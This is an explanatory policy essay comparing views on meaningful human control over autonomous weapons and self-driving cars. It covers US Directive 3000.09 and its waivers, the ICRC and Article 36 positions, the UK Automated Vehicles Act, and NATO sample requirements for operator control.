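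Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accept that planning can provide much of the human control over *deliberate* targeting, where people know in advance that a military target exists and where it is. Planning provides little control over *dynamic* targeting, where the weapon looks for targets that nobody has identified yet, because the planners can't have judged an attack on a vehicle they didn't know about. The problem is worse among civilians, and worse still if the weapon can loiter, staying in the air for a long time while it looks for something to attack. The state still has a duty of care towards those civilians, but none of its soldiers can influence what happens to them.

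Amoroso and Tamburrini judge any proposed form of control by what the human contributes. The person must be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, be answerable for violations, and take the decisions that affect people's lives and property. A commander whose involvement ends with planning can't stop a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack once the weapon is searching, and can only weakly claim to have taken the decisions about lives and property.

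They also reject the opposite extreme, a single strict rule for every weapon. Such a rule would prohibit systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles and which hardly anyone considers unlawful. Instead they propose five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two highest levels would be the default, and governments would have to agree internationally on any exception.

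| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Leaves the choice of target to the person | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | As an exception, for targets chosen in planning, or in places without civilians, such as some deserts and high seas |
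| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can override or abort | As an exception, for purely defensive systems |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission's goals, then has no further part | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Each exception would be an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. A simple rule might be "if a system only defends an inhabited base against incoming rockets, then L4 is enough." Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming would always be reasons to require L1 or L2, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

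When a crew fires a salvo of guided munitions at a specific line of enemy tanks, and the munitions divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1, because the crew has effectively chosen all the targets. In one mode, however, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" drawn by the operator and attacks what it finds there. The operator believes that the box contains valid targets but hasn't selected them, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow an exception for this. The anti-tank shell presented to the GGE is similar, since its crew chooses only a circle. Its defenders could still cite the paper's proviso that limits on space and time are acceptable if they are strict enough to make every targeting decision traceable to a person. Whether a circle 200 metres wide is strict enough is a matter of judgement.

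The scheme is more useful than either extreme because it ties the amount of control to the danger. But governments would argue over which systems are purely defensive, and a system's official level may overstate what the person does. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions, as they could at L2 or L3, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

### The life-cycle reply

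Defenders of the life-cycle view can answer that limits on use, like overrides, depend on what engineers have provided. Brimstone supports their view too. An early version worked only in its autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its existing missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. Commanders had the right rule for the point of use, but they could not use the missile under that rule until engineers had changed the design.

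The same applies to most of the controls in the SIPRI and ICRC scheme. A commander can limit a search to twenty minutes only if the weapon accepts a time limit, and a supervisor can veto a target only if the weapon displays it and either waits for a response or leaves enough time to object. Environmental controls depend less on the designer, since soldiers can fence off the area around almost any weapon.

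The point-of-use camp largely concedes this. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) rewrote the four conditions as questions for legal weapons reviews. Reviewers would ask, for instance, what other objects or people fit the weapon's target description, what the weapon reports to the commander, and whether the commander can change its settings after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to contain separate sections on training, design and use. The design section would require weapons to give operators understandable information and reasons for a proposed action, and they consider weapons that can't do so incompatible with meaningful control.

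The remaining dispute is over which stage sets the requirements for the others. Boulanin and colleagues argue that planners should begin with a specific attack, even though use comes near the end of the life cycle. Planners would work out what the system's users would need to know and do in that attack, then derive the design, tests and training from that. On this view, a time limit set by an engineer is valuable because it helps a commander judge and restrict an attack, but the commander is still needed.

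### The ICRC's position in 2026

The ICRC now combines demands from both camps. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. It seeks limits on the others, covering the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) urges governments to keep the GGE's draft requirement for human judgement and control, along with its detailed measures. It defends the draft's life-cycle requirements just as firmly, describing realistic testing and adequate predictability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". It also asks governments to restore to the draft a rule that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military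 by nature. In the paper's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Even good testing of the weapon would not have revealed that the soldiers had left the bus.

In November 2026 the CCW's members were due to consider whether to negotiate a treaty. That month ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On 24 November, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that the conduct of hostilities must stay within human control, whatever weapon, technology or method a party uses (*ICRC president*, 2026).

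Both camps hold people responsible for what a weapon does, want thorough testing and legal review, and accept that limits set in advance can be a form of control. They disagree about a weapon that has passed every earlier check but leaves nobody able to judge the particular attack. A supporter of the life-cycle view may accept such a weapon if the earlier controls are strong enough. Article 36, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, rejects it unless the limits are so tight that activating the weapon already amounts to choosing its targets.

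## The design view: human intent is built in beforehand

Article 36 used the example of the person who presses "fire" at every prompt to argue for more human judgement at the moment of attack. The US government drew a different lesson from the same example in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. It argued that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement if they only approve the machine's recommendations by reflex. On the design view, it matters most that the weapon does what its commanders and operators intend. Engineers can often ensure this better through careful specification and testing than an operator can in the last few seconds before an attack.

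The United States wants above all to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning force that harms people or things the operators did not intend to attack. Examples include accidentally killing civilians or friendly troops, and striking an authorised target after the facts have changed, for instance because negotiators have agreed a ceasefire. US policy therefore requires weapons to be designed to complete an attack within a period that fits the commander's intentions, or else break off or request input from the operator. This can prevent a strike after a ceasefire even if the weapon receives no word of it, but only if the time limit runs out before the strike, so somebody has to estimate beforehand how long the authorisation will remain sound.

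### Machines that carry out an intention

The paper's simplest examples are defences against missiles. Phalanx, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot system on land can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand. In another example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, steers it clear and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but gets the result they want.

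The collision system is a good example because the intention behind it rarely changes. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so engineers can build in the aim of avoiding it without knowing anything about a particular flight. By contrast, whether a commander wants to destroy a building may depend on who went inside that morning.

For targeting, the United States proposed limits that people choose in advance. Programmers could confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, which would make its use comparable to shelling the same area with artillery. They could also have it respond only to a signal that civilian objects rarely emit, such as a military radar frequency. The people who set the boundary or signal decide what the law allows, so the machine doesn't have to. This reasonably addresses whether the target is military, but not whether the attack is proportionate, since a radar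 beside a hospital emits the same signal as one in a desert. In its paper, the United States accepts that the commander must still make that legal judgement, which brings the design view closer to the point-of-use view.

Automation may also improve operators' judgement by taking over basic tasks and giving them more time to understand the wider situation. The paper offers no measurements of this effect, and its evidence on Patriot is mixed. It cites Patriot as a case where less human involvement may be appropriate, but it also mentions studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. It concludes that failures often come from operator error, which better training could prevent. The accidents support the claim that having a person at the controls doesn't guarantee safety, but they also show that a heavily automated weapon can still depend on its operators.

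US officials therefore objected to "human control" as a goal. They valued control only as a means of obeying the law of war. They pointed to weapons already in service, including the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own target much like the anti-tank shell presented to the GGE. In their view, a crew that fires such a shell has delegated no decision to a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini would ask whether the crew had chosen the particular vehicles.

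The paper recommended attention to all the touch points, not only design, because a laboratory may solve a problem that troops discover in use, and new rules of engagement may solve one that engineers discover in development. It opposed an international standard for human-machine interaction, arguing that new technology would make it obsolete.

### What the directive asks of designers

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the think tank CSIS noted that the 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. According to the 2018 working paper, the right level of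 judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The rule is therefore adaptable, but it sets no minimum that every weapon must meet.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the rewritten directive, sets more specific requirements for the machine. Testers must try the system in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. If it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. The controls must make clear to trained operators what they need to do and what the system will do, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers must also make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, so at least the American version of the design view still lets people stop a system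 once it is running.

The directive also accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

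The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with the argument about reflexes. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, even when software finds the candidates, alerts the operator to them and helps to rank them. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who approves every suggestion without thinking has formally selected the targets, so the weapon needs no senior review, although its makers must still meet the requirements on testing and controls. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring it under review.

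### Why weapons kept a human role and cars did not

Firlej and Taeihagh compared US weapons with US road vehicles because official policy on the two seemed to point in opposite directions. For each field, they started with the general policy, then examined the detailed rules in which officials spelled out what it meant in practice. The general policies were the 2012 directive and the transport department's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, known as AV 3.0. The detailed rules for weapons included the directive's annexes, army targeting procedures and procurement manuals. Those for vehicles were mostly state laws, because the federal government had offered only voluntary guidance.

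The study used only public material from 2012 to 2018, so it is good evidence of what officials required on paper in those years. It did not examine how operators behaved, and classified rules of engagement may have given them further instructions.

For weapons, the main form of direct control in the study is the "finger on the button", the power to stop an attack under way as a last resort. Firlej and Taeihagh also call indirect control "control by design". The vehicle rules contained similar types:

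| Type of control | Weapons | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: a person acts | The weapon uses force only on a human command | A licensed driver drives |
| Direct: a person can override | "Finger on the button" | "Hands on the wheel": a safety driver can take over |
| Direct: from a distance | Remotely controlled aircraft | Remote operators with a two-way link, as in California |
| Indirect: by design | Testing, training and legal review | Testing, data recorders and crash alerts |
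| Indirect: by "ethical code" | Not a separate type in the study | Programmed priorities for unavoidable crashes, still largely undeveloped |

AV 3.0 announced that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" that a driver was human or that anybody would be on board. The words "driver" and "operator" could in future refer to an automated system. Safety drivers could still serve as a temporary backup during road tests. At the time, Illinois and Connecticut required a driver ready to take over, California accepted remote operators, and Florida and Arizona allowed cars with no driver inside.

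Firlej and Taeihagh connect the contrast to people's fears and hopes in each field. Many feared that humans would lose control over life-and-death decisions with autonomous weapons, whereas many believed that the benefits of autonomous cars would come from removing the driver.

Driving and using weapons also differ in ways that make the policies on them easier to reconcile. Passengers in a self-driving car still decide where to go, and everybody agrees that the car should not hit anyone. Developers can build that aim into the car once, for every trip. A weapon is meant to cause harm, which may be lawful against one truck and a crime against the next, and someone has to be accountable for that distinction. Policy-makers could therefore treat the human driver as a safety measure to be replaced when a better one became available, but a commander has legal duties that a more accurate sensor can't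 take over.

Institutional differences probably mattered too. The Pentagon was writing rules for weapons its own forces would buy and use, while transport officials were dealing with private companies. Firlej and Taeihagh suggest that fear of stifling innovation discouraged regulators from demanding more.

US weapons policy gave humans a smaller role than the contrast implies. The directive concentrated on design, and Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance in it on how an operator should use the power to override. They asked whether a human would control a weapon whose operator had a veto but very little time to use it, a question the directive did not answer.

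### Waiving the tests

The design view depends on the checks on the design, and Firlej and Taeihagh found a serious gap in them. As they read the 2012 directive, senior officials could ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the testing requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive left undefined. The same waiver could remove the requirement that a weapon stop or consult its operator when it can't attack as intended. Only the legal review could not be waived, so Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that it was in effect the only binding check on design.

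If they are right, the policy could fail when troops most needed it. Its supporters argue that thorough testing justifies accepting less supervision during an attack, but the armed forces could drop both the tests and the override at once. The legal review would be only a limited safeguard, because the lawyers rely on test results to know what the weapon does.

Their reading may be too severe. The waiver appeared in Enclosure 3, the annex on senior review, but footnotes in the 2018 United States paper show that a requirement to analyse unexpected behaviour was in Enclosure 2, and that the stop-or-ask rule was also in the directive's main policy section. A Pentagon lawyer could have argued that those duties still applied after a waiver.

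The 2023 text makes that argument much stronger. Its waiver, now for "urgent military need", applies to the senior review and the two approvals. It does not cover the stop-or-ask rule, the armed services' duty to conduct legal reviews, or the testing rules, which are in a separate section and apply however the Pentagon acquires the weapon. On a plain reading, the revision closes most of the gap that Firlej and Taeihagh described.

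The revision clarified the directive without substantially changing it, as Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. The trade news site Breaking Defense reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own news article, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), stressed that the duty to use these weapons with care and within the law remained.

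A waiver still removes the check by senior officials from outside the service that wants the weapon. They normally verify that operators can exercise judgement, that the tests were realistic and that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes. Without that check, the service may have to judge for itself whether its testing was "rigorous", although the Pentagon's operational test office oversees some programmes. The 2023 text still does not define "urgent military need", and it drops the explicit protection for the legal review. Lawyers must still conduct the review, but under a waiver the senior officials need not confirm that they have.

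### The order to rewrite it in 2026

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability corresponds roughly to direct control, and steerability to indirect control. The memorandum also instructs agencies to make sure no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A maker that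 discovered a dangerous fault after delivery would have to persuade the government to act.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Gallego was also concerned about unintended harm to Americans and allies. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the revision as still pending and recommended tighter definitions.

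It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. The pressure for speed has not eased. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans for a new headquarters that would begin operating by October 2027 and help the armed forces build unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Officials working to this timetable may find it easier to call a need urgent.

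### When the machine learns

Testing is useful because the weapon issued to troops should behave like the one tested. But Firlej and Taeihagh note that a system that keeps learning changes its behaviour as it takes in new data, so nobody can test it exhaustively. They cite the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which in 2016 called conventional methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". They also found no specific standards for continuously testing autonomous weapons.

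Even a fixed version is hard to test. If it completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in a hundred attempts. This holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will look for conditions the trials did not cover.

Learning adds a further problem, because a system in service can adopt rules that nobody specified or tested. Suppose a drone recognises military trucks by their shape when it passes its tests. In service, it learns from recent missions that vehicles on a certain road at night are usually military, and begins to give that more weight. It could then mistake a lorry carrying food along that road after dark for a military truck.

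Defenders of the design view can reply that they never promised exhaustive testing. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 rules, testing continues after the weapon enters service. The armed forces collect data from it, monitor it and its surroundings for changes, and retest after any modification to check that critical safety features still work. New operating states may also need testing. Testers must also show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. If the algorithms, missions or targets differ enough from those that senior officials approved, the weapon needs fresh approval. The 2018 United States paper adds research on systems that can explain their reasoning, which would help people notice that a drone had started to classify trucks by the road they were on.

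This is a good reply for a system that learns between missions, because developers can train a new version, freeze it and test it before releasing it, as they would any other software update. If a system changes during a mission, however, the reply is poor because the retest would come after the strike. The directive's rules on retesting don't address that case separately.

Engineers can also put limits outside the part that learns. A boundary on the map or a one-hour timer can still apply whatever the software has learned about trucks, provided the software can't alter it. These limits restrict where and when a mistake can happen, but they don't prevent it, and the food lorry may well be inside the boundary. For a drone among civilian traffic, it is safer to stop it learning during flight or to have a person decide about each truck, with enough time to look.

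## Drawing the same map for a civilian product

A self-driving car works among civilians all day, and no commander decides where it goes. People still influence it at stages that correspond roughly to the six touch points for weapons. For example, a family car may be able to drive itself on motorways while its owner reads a book behind the wheel. When the system nears its limits, such as in heavy rain, it signals the owner to take over.

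Britain is a useful example because a single law, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, sets out most of the roles of the people who influence such a car. The Act is still largely a plan, and full implementation should come in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

International rules are at a similar point. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN vehicle forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving. The regulations come in two versions, one binding on the countries that apply it and the other a template. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the binding version becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within a six-month period ending in late January 2027.

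| UN touch point | Who acts for the car | What they hold | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Legislators and ministers | Laws; the level of safety a car must reach | Whether self-driving cars may use the roads, and how cautiously they drive |
| Research and development | Engineers; standards committees | Design specifications; standards | What the car detects, when it brakes, when it hands back control |
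| Testing, evaluation and certification | Test bodies; approval authorities | Test results; approvals with conditions | The roads and weather in which the car may drive itself |
| Deployment, training, command and control | Marketers, dealers and manual writers; the owner | Advertisements, demonstrations and instructions; the car's settings | When the owner switches the system on, and how far they rely on it |
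| Use and abort | The owner; a remote operator; police officers | The controls; a data link; the power to order a stop | The journey under way |
| Post-use assessment | Accident investigators; regulators; courts and insurers | Recorded data; penalties; damages and premiums | Later software, and whether the car keeps its approval |

### From Parliament to the accident report

Ministers and legislators can still keep self-driving cars off the roads. If they allow the cars, they have to decide how safe the cars must be. Under the British Act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles, and both houses of Parliament must approve the statement before ministers can authorise any car. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

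In its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, the British government proposed requiring cars to meet that standard but no higher one. It argued that nobody had a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter rule would delay the cars and their benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought the standard too low, given what the cars can do. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

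Engineers then turn "careful" into quantities, such as the gap to the vehicle in front and how heavy rain must be before the family car hands back control. Standards committees supply agreed methods for this. China's national standard for automated driving is mandatory, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that it will apply to new models from July 2027. The UN rules require makers to write a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as "a structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

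The UN rules also call for safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the automation is on. This prevents a passenger from causing a crash by grabbing the wheel, but it also prevents an owner who notices a danger the sensors have missed from steering round it, unless the engineers have provided a quick way to take control. In the weapons talks, by contrast, delegations mostly asked designers for more means of intervention.

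Makers test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, all of which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists among the requirements of the UN template. A British authorisation must then specify how each self-driving feature switches on and off, whether it needs somebody in the driver's seat, and where and in what circumstances it may operate. Officials could approve the family car for dry motorways and refuse it for town centres. Two British agencies have adapted the assessment framework that driving examiners use to judge how a machine drives.

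Deployment, training, and command and control change most when the map is redrawn for a civilian product. Buyers learn about the car from an advertisement or a dealer, then from a manual, and decide for themselves when to switch the system on. A driverless taxi has no owner in the driver's seat. For such journeys, British ministers can set up a licensing scheme for operators, who would be responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. That role is the closest on the civilian map to a commander's. An operator would need a good reputation, sound finances and competence.

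During a journey, the car may issue what the Act calls a transition demand, a signal that the person in the driver's seat must take control within a set period. The rules must aim to ensure that users with disabilities can perceive the signal and that people have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, and must also deal safely with someone who has fallen asleep and never responds. Police officers can also direct the car, using any signal its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive. Failure to comply generally counts as a traffic infraction, unless the car promptly passes the instruction to the person in the driver's seat. The weapons map includes no comparable outsider with a legal right to stop the machine.

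After a crash, British inspectors can enter premises, seize equipment and examine data to find the cause. The Act forbids them to express an opinion on blame, although readers may be able to infer it from the findings. Separately, ministers can order changes, make a company compensate road users, fine it, or suspend a car's authorisation, even if they only suspect a fault. The inspectors depend on the data recorder that the UN rules require engineers to build in. If the recorder shows that the family car skidded because it handed back control too late, the maker can send corrected software to every car of that model.

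### What does not carry over

Soldiers train under orders, but a car buyer may have passed a driving test decades ago, and nobody checks whether they have read the manual. Owners may therefore get much of what they believe about the car from sales material. A course on autonomous systems at robolabor.ee uses the term "expectation function" for, roughly, what people may expect a product to do, and connects it with marketing and legal liability. British officials have also treated advertising as a safety matter. *Automated transport*, a page by the road safety group PACTS, lists a 2025 consultation on reserving certain marketing terms for authorised self-driving vehicles.

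Compulsory training doesn't guarantee that users understand a machine. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) discusses the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensors fed a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know their aircraft had. If professional pilots can lack such basic information, a car owner who relies on an advertisement is in a worse position.

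People outside the car have not agreed to the risk. Neither have civilians in a war zone, but commanders can sometimes keep them away from the weapon. A carmaker can't do that, because a car is useful only where there are other people. A pedestrian receives no manual, may not be able to tell whether a person is driving, and gains nothing from the journey. Pedestrians do have some political influence, because British ministers must consult organisations that represent road users when they write the safety principles.

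Makers can also change a car after they have sold it. The US government's June 2026 memorandum restricts this for military AI, but makers routinely keep this ability in the civilian market. An overnight update could make a car brake later than it did the day before. The update may correct a dangerous fault or introduce one, and the owner has no practical way to test it. The UK Parliament's Act gives a designated body general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The Act also extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to its software, which covers interference by outsiders.

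Courts and insurers have a much larger role in civilian life. They act after the harm, but the prospect of damages and higher premiums may influence a maker's decisions years earlier. Researchers can also use insurers' claims records to compare automated cars with human drivers.

Civilian authorities can be more open than armies. Britain must keep a public register of authorised vehicles and publish an annual report on how they perform. In the weapons talks, governments attached reservations about national security even to sharing their experience of certification.

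### Frameworks meant for any machine

Researchers have also tried to describe human influence without tying it to weapons. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) start from the premise that a machine has no motive of its own to behave ethically. The motives come from its designers, its users and the regulators who keep order in society. Each group needs assurance that the machine will do what that group cares about, and an explanation it can use. For the family car, an engineer might want the code and test logs, an official the safety case, and the owner a clear statement that the system does not work in heavy rain.

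This adds to the weapons map, which lists what people do at each stage but not what each of them must be able to check. Charisi and colleagues also consider machines that leave some settings to the customer. If developers write the machine's ethical rules explicitly, they can verify in advance that no setting breaks a more general principle. For example, a car's owner could then choose how closely it follows other traffic, down to a minimum distance that only the maker can change. However, the division into designers, users and regulators leaves out pedestrians.

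*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a fuller scheme. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, takes two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, is able to act, and accepts moral responsibility for the results. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone.

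The two conditions can fail separately. Suppose the family car drives at full speed through standing water because its designers never considered skidding. Its behaviour doesn't reflect the reasons people have for slowing down, so it fails the tracking condition. If the car does slow down and hand over, but the owner doesn't know what the signal means and nobody else is in a position to act, it fails the tracing condition.

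Calvert arranges people by their distance from the machine's operation. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, and he calls their influence proximal. Designers, manufacturers and those who train users are further away, and regulators and society as a whole are the most distant, or distal. The diagram also includes bystanders and other machines in the surroundings as "external actors". Bystanders don't control the car, but they can affect its behaviour, for example when a child steps off the kerb.

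The framework is most useful for what happens after deployment. Calvert distinguishes two ways control can improve. In *explicit distal updating*, people at a distance deliberately make a change, such as issuing new software, tightening a regulation or retraining users. In *implicit proximal updating*, the user learns from experience, or the machine does if its software can. The UN list ends with post-use assessment and doesn't show where the lessons go. Calvert's diagram has arrows from incidents on the road back to designers and society, and from there to the car and its user.

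He generally treats learning as an improvement, which is too optimistic. Firlej and Taeihagh cite research showing that people often overestimate or underestimate what a machine can do. An owner whose car has managed a hundred dry journeys may learn to ignore the road and so be less prepared when it rains.

The framework also leaves out insurers, the courts and sellers. It includes user training, but a car buyer may never receive any and will probably see a seller's advertisement. Calvert built the framework from published work on defence, driving and healthcare, and consulted six experts on which related ideas to include. The paper doesn't test whether engineers who use the diagram produce safer machines, and Calvert presents the framework as guidance that each field must adapt.

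### How the three views read the car

Supporters of the life-cycle view will find the car a more convincing example than the anti-tank shell, because people can change its behaviour both before and after sale. The British government says its scheme of approval, authorisation and continuing regulation covers the car's "whole life". British law also partly addresses the worry that shared control dilutes responsibility, since every authorised car must have a designated body that is responsible for it at all times.

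The point-of-use view is hard to apply to self-driving cars. Under the British Act, a car travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", so strictly requiring human control at the point of use would rule out all autonomous travel. But Article 36's legal argument concerned the duties of people who decide on an attack, and an ordinary car journey involves no decision to harm anyone. Its practical argument still applies, because engineers can't foresee everything that happens on a road. If an officer is waving traffic past a burning lorry, a supporter of this view would want somebody to have the information, time and power to respond. They could also object that the draft British safety principles leave out the handover to the person in the driver's seat, which the government intends to cover in other rules.

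The car is the most favourable case for the design view, since everyone on the road wants it not to crash. Supporters of that view can cite the government's figure that human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. But a machine might not have avoided all of those collisions, and machines make errors of their own.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts, most importantly whether driverless cars are safer. The British consultation cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than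 ordinary drivers in the places where they operate. It doesn't establish that every maker's cars would, or that Waymo's match a careful and competent driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

Another question is whether a person can take over in time. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed between two and 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 63 metres in two seconds and more than 800 metres in 26. If many owners are slow, engineers can't rely on human control at the point of use in an emergency and have to make the car stop safely by itself. If most are quick and the car gives early warning, a human backup is more useful.

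Remote supervision may not fill the gap. Calvert and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2014 that put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of poor control systems and displays. The technology has changed since then, but these were design problems, so a remote operator also depends on what engineers provide.

People on board can also limit the damage after something goes wrong. In a study that Calvert and colleagues describe, researchers reviewed 100 shipping accidents and asked what would have happened on autonomous ships. They judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences because nobody would have been there to deal with them. With a driverless taxi, someone else would have to help a trapped passenger or move a disabled car out of traffic. Crash rates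 don't measure whether anyone does, so investigators would also need to record what happened in the minutes after each crash.

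## Do specifications and standards settle what the machine does?

Engineers have to turn an aim such as "careful" driving or "enough" time for an operator into a requirement before anybody can test for it. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as an unambiguous, testable or measurable statement about a product or process that the product must meet to be acceptable. A customer can reject a machine that fails a requirement, but has much weaker grounds for rejecting one that falls short of an aim.

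### From an aim to a number

The NATO research group HFM-330 drafted sample requirements for human control. The group started from six dimensions of control that an earlier NATO team had worked out. Each is a matter of degree, so an operator may have plenty of time but little idea of what the machine is doing.

| Dimension | What it measures | Sample requirement, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the user | Provide [sufficient freedom of choice] |
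| Ability to affect the system | What the user can change, live or by setting limits in advance | Provide [sufficient functionality], and a way to limit effects, for example by time, area or permitted action |
| Time | Whether the user can take in information, decide and act | Provide [sufficient time] to do all of this |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the user's picture is accurate enough for an informed choice | Provide information for a [sufficiently accurate] picture, including of the period when nobody will be supervising |
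| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows the system's state and the basis for its recommendations | Provide information for a [sufficiently accurate] understanding of its state |
| Ability to predict | Whether the user can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances | Provide information to predict behaviour with [sufficient accuracy] |

The square brackets are in the group's original text. Each project has to analyse its users and missions, put measurable criteria in the brackets and add acceptance tests. Many of these tests will involve trained users in a simulator or in the field. Until a project does this, a supplier could argue that almost any machine complies.

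Suppose a navy orders an unmanned patrol boat that classifies other vessels and moves to block any it judges a threat. An operator on shore can veto the manoeuvre. The boat's cameras can recognise a vessel at 600 metres, and the boat must begin to block at 150 metres. If the two vessels head straight for each other at 15 metres a second each, the gap closes at 30 metres a second, which gives the operator 15 seconds to veto the manoeuvre.

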